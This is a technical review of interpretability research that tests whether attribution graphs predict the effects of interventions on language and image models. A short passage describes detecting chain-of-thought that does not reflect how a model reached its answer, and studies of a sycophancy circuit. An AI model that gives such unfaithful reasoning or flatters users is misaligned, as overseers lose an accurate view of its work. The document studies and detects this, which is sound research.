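| Attention patterns | Answers that followed the changed digit |
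|---|---|
| Free to respond | 21.1% |
| Fixed to those from unaltered runs on other problems | 73.3% |
| Fixed to those from altered runs on other problems | 14.7% |

Fixing the attention patterns did not by itself cause the increase, since using patterns from altered runs had no such effect. Kang and colleagues conclude that the model responded to the altered digit by shifting its attention and relying less on that step. Changes in the middle layers usually produced the altered result, while changes in earlier or later layers mostly left the original result. The researchers suggest that a change in the middle layers comes too late for the model to adjust its attention but early enough to affect the answer.

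They altered written numbers rather than features, and an arithmetic mistake in the text may affect the model more than a small change to one feature. One could also count the shift in attention as part of the digit's total effect. On that reading, 21.1% describes the effect of altering the digit, while 73.3% is closer to how much the model relies on the digit in an undisturbed run. If a test of an attribution graph gives very different results with frozen and free attention, the graph may describe the original run correctly but fail to predict the intervention's effect.

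## What the intervention experiments found

Published tests of attribution graphs differ in what the researchers changed, what they allowed to respond to the change, and what they measured, so the tests are relevant to different conclusions. Conclusion 2 is that changing the source features would change the underlying model's output. Conclusion 3 is that this effect passes through particular intermediate features.

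| Experiment | What changed | Attention | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acronym, Michael Jordan and addition | Hand-made groups of features | Frozen | 2, partly 3 |
| Removals on 20 prompts | Every feature in the graph, one at a time | Frozen | 2 |
| Same change in both models | Features and other directions at one position | Frozen in both | Whether the graph's model responds like the real one |
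| Swapped facts in Gemma-2-2B | Groups labelled by rule | Free | 2 |
| Planning in Qwen-3 | Features for a later word or rhyme | Free in the rhyming tests | 2 and 3 |
| Edits to generated images | Features or groups of two to six | Free | 2 |

### Three case studies

Ameisen and colleagues tested three of their graphs by setting groups of features to the negative of their original values. They kept attention patterns fixed throughout.

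The first graph explains why the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for each word activate a group of features that promotes the word's first letter, and these groups lead to the answer. Reversing the features for a word lowered the activity of the group for its initial, but a direct edge nearly guarantees that result. The test of "say DA_", a group further along, was more informative. That group's activity fell when the researchers reversed either the "Digital" features or the "Analytics" features, as we would expect if it combines the two letters.

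In the Michael Jordan graph, reversing either the Michael Jordan group or the sport group greatly lowered the "basketball" logit but had a smaller effect on the other group. Ameisen and colleagues take this as confirmation that the two paths run in parallel. But if the Michael Jordan features are all on the name, reversing the sport features could not have affected them, because "sport" comes after "Jordan" in the prompt and a transformer passes information only forwards. In that case, only reversing the Michael Jordan group tested whether the paths are parallel.

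Reversing the basketball features also had a large effect on the logit. These results support conclusion 2 with attention frozen. For conclusion 3, they show that both the Michael Jordan features and the proposed mediator, the basketball features, affect the answer, but not how much of the Michael Jordan features' effect passes through the basketball features. Measuring that share requires setting the basketball features to the values they take without the Michael Jordan features.

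The third case study examined 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku because its features were clearer than the smaller model's. The graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a group that responds to that combination, which feeds features for sums ending in 5. Other features represent a sum of about 92, and combining this with the last digit gives 95.

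| Reversed features | Last-digit path | Size path |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit of either number | Suppressed | Mostly intact |
| Approximate size of either number | Unaffected | Suppressed |

This is the most convincing of the three case studies, because general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce both patterns. Reversing the "ends in 6" features gave 98, and reversing the "ends in 9" features gave 91. Both answers keep the 9 in the tens place, as the graph implies, but the diagram doesn't explain why the last digit was 8 in one case and 1 in the other. Reversing the group for the combination of 6 and 9 spread the model's answers over about five numbers, which is consistent with the model still computing the approximate size of the answer but not its last digit.

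### Removing every feature on 20 prompts

Researchers choose their case studies and the groups within them. For a less selective test, Ameisen and colleagues used constrained patching to remove every feature in turn on 20 prompts. They measured how far each removal shifted the model's output probabilities (the KL divergence) and compared the shift with three predictors. The influence score, which adds up all paths to the output, predicted the shift best, followed by the feature's direct edge to the output and then its activation.

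Influence made better predictions than direct edges, which is evidence that the longer paths in the graph reflect something in the underlying model. If those paths were artefacts of the transcoder, including them should have made the predictions worse. But the KL divergence counts any change in the output, so a feature that favours "basketball" over "football" could get the same score as one that does the opposite.

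They also tested how removing a feature affected later features. They measured the change in each later feature as a fraction of its original activation, then compared it with the removed feature's influence on that later feature in the graph. The average Spearman correlation was 0.72. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so it would be 1 if the rankings by influence and by effect matched exactly, whatever the actual sizes. The square of 0.72 is 0.52, so the ranking by influence accounts for roughly half the variation in the ranking by effect. In the three examples they plotted, few pairs had high influence but no effect, or low influence but a large effect.

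For someone deciding whether to trust a particular edge, the figure has three limitations:

- It ignores signs. Influence scores have no sign, so the researchers used the absolute value of each effect. A graph with half its signs wrong could score just as well.
- It combines direct and indirect connections. With attention frozen, the direct ones are nearly certain to be confirmed, so the correlation for indirect effects alone could be lower.
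- It covers only features that were active on the original prompt. Features that switched on after a removal were not among the targets, although they could affect the result by compensating for the loss.

### Making the same change in both models

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model exactly, so the most general test is to make the same change to that model and the underlying model and compare the effects. Ameisen and colleagues did this at single token positions. They changed an earlier feature, added a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, or added a random direction. They then compared the resulting change in activations between the two models at each later layer.

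One layer after the change, the differences had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. A cosine of 1 would mean identical directions. To see how the two numbers are related, let c be the cosine and k the size of the replacement model's response divided by the size of the underlying model's. If we express the squared error as a fraction of the underlying model's squared response, then

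error = 1 + k² − 2kc

With c = 0.8 and k = 1, the error is exactly 0.4. The reported figures are therefore what we would get from two responses of equal size pointing 37 degrees apart. (They are averages, and k = 0.6 gives the same error, so this is only a consistency check.)

The agreement got worse with each further layer, and the sizes diverged much more than the directions. Under the formula, if c stays at 0.8 but the replacement model's response grows to twice the correct size, the error rises to 1.8, which is worse than the error of 1 from predicting no response at all.

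Larger transcoders reconstruct the MLP layers more accurately than smaller ones, but their responses to interventions matched the model's slightly less well in direction and clearly less well in size. Better reconstruction on ordinary text therefore does not guarantee better predictions about interventions. Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders were about equally accurate in direction. Per-layer transcoders had lower error one layer after the intervention, but in the largest versions their error accumulated slightly faster over several layers.

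Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that these results seem at odds with their successful case studies. But the case studies were an easier test. The researchers changed whole groups, usually by a large amount and over the range of layers with the strongest effect, and then checked whether the activity of other groups rose or fell. A model that gets the size of a distant effect badly wrong can still pass this test. The 0.72 correlation is also compatible with large errors in size, because it depends only on rank order.

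The researchers froze attention in both models, so the 0.8 measures only how well the transcoder imitates the MLP layers. Agreement could be lower with a model whose attention is not frozen.

### Swapping facts with attention free

Birardi and Paulo let attention change in response to their interventions. They gave Gemma-2-2B questions that require two steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and built an attribution graph for each. To change an answer about Indiana to one about Minnesota, for example, they multiplied the features labelled as Indiana by −2 and added the features labelled as Minnesota at 20 times their original strength.

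Each question has three groups of features, one each for the item in the prompt (a city), the intermediate step (its state) and the answer (the capital). The researchers tried all seven combinations of these groups and counted a swap as successful if any combination worked. When the standard strength failed, they searched for a better one. The table gives the success rates.

| Subject | Pairs | All three groups, standard strength | Best of seven combinations, with search | Random features, with search | Most influential features, with search |
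|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 31.4% | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 6.7% | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Company founders | 132 | 23.5% | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First names of painters | 90 | 4.4% | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

Even the best results leave miss rates of 27%, 22%, 58% and 81%. The definition of success was also lenient. For instance, a swap counted as a success if one word of the intended answer appeared anywhere in the continuation. A swap from Georges Seurat to Claude Monet counted even though the probability of "Claude" never rose above about 6%.

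The labelled groups had more chances to succeed than the controls, because they were tried in seven combinations, while the random control got three sets of features and the influence control got one. For state capitals, choosing the best combination raised the success rate from 31.4% to 69.8%, and searching for a better strength added three more percentage points. A fairer comparison uses all three labelled groups together at the standard strength, where single random sets succeeded in 4.6% of cases for capitals and at most 0.5% for the other subjects. The labelled groups still do better in all four subjects, but by only a few percentage points for books and painters. The 4.6% is hard to reconcile with the 0.7% in the table, which is for the best of several random attempts and so can't be lower than the average attempt. The two may have been scored differently.

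For swaps that should end in "Austin", Birardi and Paulo also tried groups that a person had labelled on a public version of the Dallas graph. These succeeded from 38 of the other 49 states, almost as often as the automatic groups, which succeeded from 40. They then shuffled the human labels as another control, which did get the same seven combinations and the same search. None of the 49 swaps worked. This is good evidence that it matters which features go together, although the shuffled groups also carried less than a third as much influence.

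The poor results for the most influential features are consistent with the finding that influence predicts the effects of removals, because the removal test measured how much the output changed, while the swap test required it to change to one particular answer. The suppression rates show the same difference. For book authors, random features suppressed the original answer in 88.1% of cases and labelled features in only 64.4%, but the random features never produced the intended author. Influence is therefore a better guide to whether a feature matters than to which answer it supports.

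Swapping the feature groups separately also tests conclusion 3. If a model works from the city to the state to the capital, swapping only the city features should also change the state and capital features, and therefore the answer. This worked in 8.3% of cases, compared with 24.1% for the state features alone and 19.8% for the capital features alone. Adding the city features to a swap of the other two groups lowered the success rate from 43.6% to 31.5%. For books, swapping the character features worked in 8.9% of cases, compared with 63.3% for the book features.

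These results show that finding a source feature at the start of a path is not enough to control the answer at its end. They don't refute the two-step path, because a 20-fold amplification may overwhelm the steps that normally turn a city into a state, and the city groups may contain features that merely detect a word. Birardi and Paulo suggest that some of the misses occur because the graphs assume fixed attention while the experiments let it change. They did not repeat the swaps with attention frozen, so we don't know how many misses this explains.

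Some failures showed that labels were too broad. A swap to Kansas produced "Hutchinson", a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka. Swapping only the company features to make the model name the founder of Oculus produced "Rift", the company's headset. In both cases, the intervention activated a related concept but not the one the label suggested.

### Planning a later word

Hanna and Ameisen began with a testable definition of planning. A model plans only if it has an internal representation of a later word that meets two conditions. The representation must cause the model to produce that word (forward planning), and it must also cause the model to choose earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). For example, a feature for "accountant" meets the first condition if it causes the model to write "accountant", but to meet the second it must also cause the model to write "an"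 beforehand.

The intervention experiments tested five Qwen-3 models on choosing "a" or "an" before a described noun, choosing "is" or "are" before the answer to a subtraction, and completing rhyming couplets.

| Model size | "An" where required | "Is" where required | Switches to a new rhyme when steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never; always "a" | Fails | Less often than larger models |
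| 4 billion | Sometimes | Just below chance | Less often than larger models |
| 8 billion | More often than at 4 billion | Always | About 40% |
| 14 billion | Over 80% | Always | About 40% |

The smaller models could do the subtraction but still wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog", so the error was not in their arithmetic.

On the article task, changing the features for the planned noun ("planning features") altered how often the models correctly chose "an". Zeroing random features from the same position, as a control, occasionally made the models less accurate, but amplifying them never helped. Amplifying the planning features also helped in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. When these models wrongly chose "a", far fewer planning features were active than when they correctly chose "an", which may be why they failed.

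The interventions had almost no effect on examples requiring "a". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning matters mostly when a model has to override its preference for the more common article. Finding a planning feature in a graph for a noun that takes "a", such as "therapist", would therefore not show that the feature determined the article.

For "an", the results support conclusion 2 on many prompts. They also support part of conclusion 3, since most of the effect disappeared when other features could not respond. Direct edges alone therefore can't explain the effect. But freezing every other feature blocks all the indirect routes at once, so the experiment doesn't show that the "say a/an" features are the ones that carry the effect. The researchers intervened during an ordinary run of the model, which suggests that attention could respond, though they don't discuss this for the article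 task.

A small experiment with Chinese sentences showed how an intervention can reveal a step missing from the graph. Chinese places a measure word between a number and a noun, much as English has "two loaves of bread", and the right measure word depends on the noun. The graphs for ten sentences contained features for the upcoming noun but often none for the specific measure word. Swapping the noun features between sentences changed the measure word as expected in up to 52.2% of cases, and blocking indirect effects roughly halved the effect of the swap. Part of that effect therefore passed through an intermediate step between the noun features and the measure word, even where the transcoder had no feature for that step.

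In Spanish, where the models had to choose between "el" and "la", the interventions had little effect. The researchers found few planning features to change, so this result is weak evidence about whether such features affect this choice when they are present.

### Rhymes and the role of attention

The couplet experiments tested planning over a longer distance, with attention free to change. At the end of a couplet's first line, Hanna and Ameisen reversed the features for its rhyming sound and amplified those from another couplet. The two largest models then ended the next line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. That is below their normal rhyming rate, but the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed only about 60% of the time even without intervention. The results therefore supported the claim that these models plan rhymes ahead.

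The experiments did not find backward planning, in which a model chooses earlier words to prepare for a rhyme. If the models had planned this way, the words leading up to the new rhyme should have made it easier to produce. The researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the steered one, then steered the models towards the new rhyme in each. The models produced it about equally often in both. In larger models, the earlier steering had changed words in the middle of the line, but not in a way that prepared for the new rhyme.

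This negative result is valuable because a reader could easily conclude from a graph of the same behaviour that the model had planned the whole second line. The graph would show positive paths from rhyme features at the end of the first line to the final word of the second. The paths to that word are real, but only a test of the words in between can support the claim about the whole line.

A few results suggested planning over shorter distances. Some couplet graphs contained a feature for a specific word, such as "night", shortly before the model wrote it. Amplifying such features in ordinary stories sometimes produced a fitting phrase, such as "in the night" or "a recurring dream". But even in the largest model, only about 10% of outputs contained the word, had adapted to it and were coherent.

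The researchers also used the couplets to test a mechanism that works through attention. As a model nears the end of the second line, certain features seem to make it attend back to the end of the first, where it finds the sound to match. On couplets that the models had originally rhymed correctly, strongly reversing these features lowered rhyming accuracy to below 20% in all but the smallest model. To isolate the role of attention, the researchers found the five heads whose attention to the first line fell most, and redirected only those heads. Rhyming got much worse, but accuracy stayed 20 to 30 percentage points higher than when they reversed the features. So the features probably act partly through those heads and partly in other ways.

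### Editing generated images

Image models provide a different test because the graph covers only part of the computation. *DifFRACT* traces features in FLUX.1[schnell], a model that turns random noise into an image in four steps. Each graph explains one feature at one layer and step. To test features, *DifFRACT* scales them throughout the image and evaluates the finished picture. The transcoder replaces the MLP layer containing the feature, and the rest of the model runs normally, including attention and 38 later blocks that the graphs don't cover.

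To limit bias from their own expectations, the researchers had people compare images in ten of the experiments without knowing which had been altered. Five experiments had three raters each, and the raters agreed well (pairwise Cohen's kappa of 0.71 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). The search for examples was exploratory, covering about 2,000 features and 150 graphs. But the researchers kept graphs that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later worked, which reduces the risk of reporting only successes.

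One set of experiments tried to correct a colour prior, a model's habit of giving an object its usual colour. When the interventions were the same size, features chosen from the graph corrected the colour more often than the target feature alone did. They also destroyed the object less often than features chosen for tending to be active at the same time as the target. The second comparison matters more for attribution graphs because it tests whether the graph's connections add anything to a list of active features. The colour results held in a related model, FLUX.1[dev], and were in the same direction in SD3.5-medium, though a vision-language model was the only rater for both.

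These are total effects on the image. They show that the graph can help find useful features to change, but not that the effect follows the path drawn in the graph. Yang and colleagues ran their steering experiments on the replacement model of a vision-language model and judged the results only by inspection, so those experiments are weaker evidence, even about the replacement model.

### Near and distant effects

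In these experiments, how much we can rely on a graph depends heavily on the distance between cause and effect. Over one layer with attention frozen, the replacement model predicts the direction of a change fairly well and its size acceptably, but over many layers its predicted sizes are unreliable. Distance in the text also matters, because a signal can reach a later word only through attention, which the graph treats as fixed.

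A path from an early feature to the answer usually covers both kinds of distance. A claim about such a path is easier to check in stages, for example from the Michael Jordan features to the basketball features, and then from those to the logit. Each stage is shorter, so the graph's prediction is more likely to hold. But even if every stage has the predicted effect, the whole path may not, because other routes from the first feature may cancel it.

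### Direction and size

The evidence is better for the direction of effects than for their size. A cosine of 0.8 still leaves room for wrong signs. If we measured both models' responses along a randomly chosen direction, they would have the same sign with probability

1 − 37/180 ≈ 0.8

So about one in five would disagree, even one layer after the change. Features are not random directions, and disagreements should be rarest where the predicted effect is large. A strong edge is therefore much safer evidence than a weak edge of whether the effect is positive or negative.

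The sizes of features' effects are harder to predict, even when the graph ranks the features well. A claim that one feature matters twice as much as another therefore requires measuring both effects directly, even if the graph shows that ratio.

### Single features and groups

Most of the clear successes came from changing groups of features, possibly because errors partly cancel when effects are combined. Suppose the graph predicts an effect of +1 for each of 16 features, and the actual effects scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 2. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a single feature's effect has the predicted sign 69% of the time. The combined effect of all 16 has a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 8, so it has the predicted sign 98% of the time. Errors that all the features share, such as those from a frozen normalization denominator, would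 not cancel.

Redundancy is another possible reason, because when one of several similar features is changed, the others may still produce the same effect. Birardi and Paulo tried to make Gemma name the founder of Facebook using only the most influential 1, 3, 5 or 10 of the 67 features they had selected. None of these smaller sets worked, although the full set sometimes did. However, they tried only strengths of 20 and above, and many of their other swaps worked only at lower strengths.

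The human-labelled groups for Dallas worked almost as well as the automatic ones, even though they amplified an average of four features at a time instead of about 97. The choice of features seems to matter more than their number, and when a test of 97 features succeeds, a handful of them may be responsible. To support a claim about one feature, researchers need to change that feature alone, and also remove it from the group to see whether the rest still produce the effect.

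## Moving from one prompt to a claim about behaviour

Even a thoroughly tested graph of the Michael Jordan prompt supports conclusions 2 and 3 for that prompt only. To support conclusion 4, that the model answers other prompts of this kind in the same way, researchers have to define the population of such prompts, sample from it and repeat the experiment on the sample.

### Effects on one prompt and average effects

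Méloux and colleagues distinguish the effect of a component on a single input from its average effect. If x is a prompt, x′ is the prompt that supplies the replacement value, and M is the component's value, the single-input effect is

S(x, x′) = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

and the average effect is

μ = E[S(x, x′)]

where the average runs over all pairs of prompts in the population. We usually have to estimate μ from a sample, which must vary the replacement prompts as well as the original ones. For questions about athletes, that means varying the athlete, the sport, the wording and the athlete whose features we swap in. Replacing Michael Jordan's features with another basketball player's may hardly change the answer, while replacing them with a tennis player's may change it completely.

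The number of prompts needed depends on how much the effect varies across prompts. If its standard deviation is half its mean, 25 random prompts give an estimate with a standard error of 10% of the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the same precision requires 100 prompts.

An average can also hide large differences between prompts. Suppose suppressing a group of features lowers the correct logit by 3 on half of the prompts and raises it by 1 on the other half. The average fall is 1, the same as if the logit had fallen by 1 on every prompt. Conclusion 4 is about how the model answers each prompt, so we should also report the share of prompts on which the predicted effect appears. Small samples leave this share quite uncertain. If the effect appears on every prompt in a random sample of 20, the true share could still be as low as 86% (at 95% confidence).

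Researchers must not choose which prompts to test by how clear the graphs look. If they test a mechanism only on prompts with readable graphs, which were a minority for Lindsey and colleagues, they learn little about the other prompts, where the model may be doing something else.

### Stating what the evidence can distinguish

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers often draw conclusions that don't generalise because they never define what they are measuring. They ask researchers to specify three things:

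- The *estimand* is the quantity that would answer the question. For the Michael Jordan graph, it could be the average fall in the correct sport's logit when we suppress the athlete's features, over a defined set of questions about athletes.
- The *intervention class* is the set of changes that the claim covers. Setting features to zero, reversing them and swapping them with another athlete's are different interventions, and results for one may not hold for the others.
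- The *equivalence class* is the set of explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart. If we measure only the logit, for example, this class includes both an effect through the basketball features and an effect through the direct edges.

More varied prompts can shrink the equivalence class. Joshi and colleagues give the example of data in which sentiment and topic always change together, so no method can separate the two. Similarly, if every prompt about Michael Jordan is about basketball, we can't tell a feature for the man from a feature for his sport. Adding prompts about the year he played baseball would help distinguish them.

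They also sort causal questions using Pearl's ladder, which has three rungs. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one. Applied to our example, the rungs are:

| Rung | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Are the Michael Jordan features usually active when the model answers "basketball"? | Activations recorded on many prompts |
| Intervention | Does suppressing them lower the logit on average? | The same change made on a sample of prompts |
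| Counterfactual | Would the logit have been lower on this prompt without them? | The same prompt, run again with the features suppressed |

An attribution graph does not fit neatly on any rung of the causal ladder. Its edges are counterfactual effects on one prompt in the local replacement model, but for the underlying model they are predictions that nobody has yet tested by intervening. The graph is still better evidence than a correlation between two features, because it is computed using the attention heads' real OV matrices and so shows how one feature could affect the other.

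In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence behind them. They found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, though the count depends on how one reads common verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". They attribute the gap between wording and evidence to the fact that the field's vocabulary is still new, rather than to unreliable findings.

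### Which counterfactuals we can check

Joshi and colleagues write that claims about what a model would have output for the same prompt under an unobserved intervention "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". This is too strong for claims about changing activations, because we can rerun a deterministic network on the same prompt with one activation changed and observe the counterfactual output. If the model samples its answers, we can use the same random numbers in both runs.

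Their own examples include counterfactuals of this kind. They define a set of components S as necessary on a prompt x₀ if setting its values to zero would have changed the output:

y with S set to zero (x₀) ≠ y(x₀)

One extra run of the network settles a counterfactual question about a single prompt. The question requires a model of what is held fixed, which the network itself provides, and the researcher can choose which parts may respond. Counterfactual claims, the top rung of the ladder of causation, are therefore often the easiest to establish for a network. A claim about the average effect takes more work because it requires many such runs.

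Caution is justified for counterfactuals about concepts. To test whether the model would have answered "basketball" if it had not recognised Michael Jordan, we could set the Michael Jordan features to zero, or replace them with their values for an invented name or their average over many names. Each rerun gives an exact answer, but the answers may differ, and nothing in the network determines which edit amounts to "not recognising" him. The choice of transcoder adds to the problem, because another transcoder might divide the same activity into different features.

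Reruns also can't show that a mechanism is the only one, since a different set of components might have the same effect. Rerunning one prompt doesn't establish what would happen on another. Joshi and colleagues accept that a counterfactual result can hold "for this forward pass", but say that extending it to other inputs requires further assumptions.

### Why it is hard to combine graphs

An obvious way to generalise is to build graphs for many prompts and look for what they share. Ameisen and colleagues tried a simple version with twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". Each feature was active on only some of the prompts, whereas a single feature for saying "during" should have been active on all twelve. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew. A smaller transcoder might have more general features, but it would capture less of the model's computation.

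This makes averages misleading. Suppose a "say during" feature is active on 3 of the 12 prompts and has an edge of 2 to the "during" logit each time. Its average edge over all 12 is 0.5. A general preposition feature with an edge of 0.6 on every prompt would rank higher, even if more specific features contributed most of the logit on each prompt. Averaging whole groups of features avoids this, but only if we can decide in advance which features belong together. *ADAG* groups features by how they respond to their inputs and affect the output, which might help match features that do the same job in different contexts.

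Graphs for different prompts can still share features. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) built graphs that explain the score of a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept such as toxicity in the model's activations. The graphs shared a core of features across prompts, while their less influential parts varied.

Another approach is to skip the prompts and study connections that never change. When a source feature s and a target feature t are at the same position, part of the edge between them is the source's activation multiplied by a fixed *virtual weight*:

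V(s→t) = e_t · Σ_ℓ d_s,ℓ

Here e_t is the target's encoder vector, and the sum adds the source's decoder vectors for the layers between the two features. The virtual weight leaves out signals that attention carries from other positions, so it cannot represent a connection from features on "Jordan" to features on a later word.

Virtual weights also suffer from interference, meaning connections between features that are never active together. Interference arises because millions of features share one residual stream. Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights for a feature that promotes the names of games, and many connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

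To filter out these connections, they multiply each weight by a measure of how often the features are active together:

weighted connection = V(s→t) × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

Here a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and target features, and E is the average over a large body of text. The table shows the result for three invented source features with the same target.

| Source | Virtual weight | Average source activation, weighted by the target's | Weighted connection |
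|---|---|---|---|
| Never active with the target | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Often active with the target | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Switches the target off whenever it is active | −4 | 0 | 0 |

The formula correctly removes the first source. It also removes the third, even though suppressing the target is a real effect. For the game feature, the weighted list was much easier to interpret than the original. But some tiny weights rose to the top because the two features they connect were often active together, so the formula does more than filter out interference.

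Ameisen and colleagues had more success when they restricted the domain to sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They didn't need to sample prompts, because they could run Haiku on all 10,000 sums. They kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them, and most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for "6 + 9" and for "7 + 8" both fed features for saying a number ending in 5, so the last-digit path in the graph for 36 + 59 is one case of a general pattern. However, these connections are weights in the replacement model, and showing that Haiku itself uses the pattern on all 10,000 sums would require interventions on a sample of them.

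### How much the results depend on data and settings

Méloux and colleagues measured what happens when researchers combine effects from many prompts. They studied circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small and two Llama models with one billion parameters each. In GPT-2 small, estimating the effects with gradients made them vary even more between prompts, often with a standard deviation larger than the mean.

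They then averaged estimated effects over a dataset, selected the most important edges and repeated the procedure with different data. They compared pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges both circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. They also measured how often a circuit alone gave a different answer from the full model.

| Change to the data | Average overlap | Average rate of different answers |
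|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts with replacement | 0.561 | 44% |
| Generating new datasets | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing the prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Resampling changed the circuits more than paraphrasing did, perhaps partly because each resample omits about a third of the original prompts and repeats others. The averages also cover different tasks, since the researchers did not paraphrase the prompts for subject–verb agreement, on which the circuits performed especially badly in at least one model.

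Changing the settings had larger effects. On the task of naming a later year, two versions of the same method found circuits of 28 and 10 edges in the instruction-tuned Llama model. The circuits shared only three edges (an overlap of 0.086), yet their answers differed from the full model's 19% and 20% of the time. A good score therefore did not identify a unique circuit, the problem Joshi and colleagues describe with equivalence classes.

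On the "Mary and John" task, circuits of six and nine edges shared one edge, an overlap of 0.071. This result is less informative because both circuits disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts and so explained little of its behaviour.

Méloux and colleagues recommend resampling the data at least 100 times and reporting the average overlap. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

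These figures do not apply directly to a single attribution graph. Recomputing a graph with the same prompt, transcoder and settings gives the same edges, and those edges are exact in the local replacement model, so there is no sampling noise or gradient error. Variation between prompts also affects attribution graphs, and it may be greater for features than for attention heads because features are more specific. In both cases, when researchers keep only connections above a threshold, a small change in an average can add or remove one.

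*CircuitSteer* (2026) offers closer evidence because its circuits connect sparse autoencoder features. It resampled the examples used to find two circuits in Gemma-2-2B, one for toxic text and one for sycophancy (a tendency to flatter or agree with the user). Edge overlap between the resampled circuits was 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy. Researchers can change a model's behaviour by adding steering vectors to its activations. The vectors built from the resampled circuits were still nearly the same each time (cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97), because averaging over many features makes them insensitive to which edges the circuit contains. The experiment used only two samples, but it suggests that researchers can reliably change a behaviour without reliably identifying the connections behind it.

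### Predicting mistakes from a graph

Some researchers use graphs to predict whether an answer is right, which does not require the edges to be true effects. If we reversed the sign of every edge in every graph, each causal reading would be wrong, but a classifier based on influence scores and edge counts would be exactly as accurate because those features ignore signs. Transcoders also reconstruct unusual text badly, so if models make more mistakes on such text, a classifier could use reconstruction error to predict them.

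The best-known example is a classifier that Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) describe in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. They replaced the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders and built a graph for each step of the model's written reasoning. They then trained the classifier to detect incorrect steps from summary statistics of each graph, such as the number of active features, the average influence and the density of edges. AUROC, given here as a percentage, is the probability that the classifier gives a random incorrect step a higher error score than a random correct one, so 50 is chance.

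| Task | Classifier on graphs | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92.5 | 76.5 |
| Boolean logic | 75.9 | 58.8 |
| School maths problems | 70.2 | 62.6 |

The graphs clearly contain information about errors that the alternatives missed, but in practice even the arithmetic classifier would raise many false alarms. When set to catch 95% of the errors, it also flagged 37% of the correct steps. Only 1.2% of the steps were wrong, so out of 1,000 steps it would catch about 11 of the 12 errors and flag about 366 correct steps.

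The learned patterns were also specific to each task. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.0 on the school maths problems, and one trained on Boolean logic scored 44.4, which is worse than chance. Training on all three tasks together restored most of the performance. The classifier also didn't depend much on how the features were connected. Removing the edge and path statistics lowered the arithmetic score only from 92.5 to 90.9, although the remaining influence scores also depend on the edges.

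Zhao and colleagues ran two interventions. In one, the model was evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) and multiplied 7 by 14 too early. Setting a multiplication feature in the last layer to zero led it to add 7 first and reach the correct answer, 147. In the other, amplifying a multiplication feature changed the answer from −42 to the correct −41. They conclude that the patterns their classifier detects are causally involved in errors. The experiments support the narrower claim that these features affected the answer in two cases. They do not show that a graph's density or average influence causes mistakes, or how often the same changes would make a correct step wrong.

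*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* addresses a different question: whether written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. Its method, CIE-Scorer, compares a representation learned from attribution graphs with one based on the model's activations for the written sentences. It reached 69% to 78% accuracy on four datasets, versus 53% to 74% for a language model that judged the text. CIE-Scorer replaces words in the reasoning to choose which positions to trace, but the paper reports no interventions on the features in the graphs. Human annotators labelled the data using fixed criteria, so the accuracy measures agreement with their judgements and does not confirm any particular path inside the model.

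Other studies find that a graph's shape is informative, but they disagree about which shape accompanies accuracy. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers on each of three datasets where a model answers questions using retrieved documents. Graphs for correct answers had longer paths, more connections and less influence concentrated in a single node. Palit and colleagues found more concentrated influence in graphs for accurate probes, and their graph statistics predicted probe accuracy well (a rank correlation of 0.91). Since the two studies conflict on concentration, a concentrated graph cannot be a general sign that a model is working correctly.

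*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) analysed the graphs of 23 failures on realistic benchmarks and found that no single structural measure clearly separated them into groups. It examined only failures, so it does not contradict the studies that compared failures with successes. But it suggests that identifying the kind of error from a graph's shape will be harder than detecting an error.

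Some of a predictor's accuracy may also come from information unrelated to edges. *CodeCircuit*, which predicts whether generated code is correct, takes the model's confidence in its top token as one of its inputs. A fair test of what the graph adds would compare the full classifier with one that uses only confidence. Zhao and colleagues included such a comparison, and confidence alone scored just 61.9 on arithmetic.

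Guo and colleagues also ran interventions, and report that strengthening the question's influence on how the model used the documents reduced errors. Palit and colleagues removed features in Gemma-2-2B that appeared only in the graphs for a toxicity probe. This lowered the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the next token. Removing features that appeared only in the graphs for the next token changed that token every time and barely affected the probe. But in Llama-3.2-1B, removing a truthfulness probe's features had almost no effect on that probe. These are causal results about groups of features, and they would hold even if the graph statistics predicted nothing.

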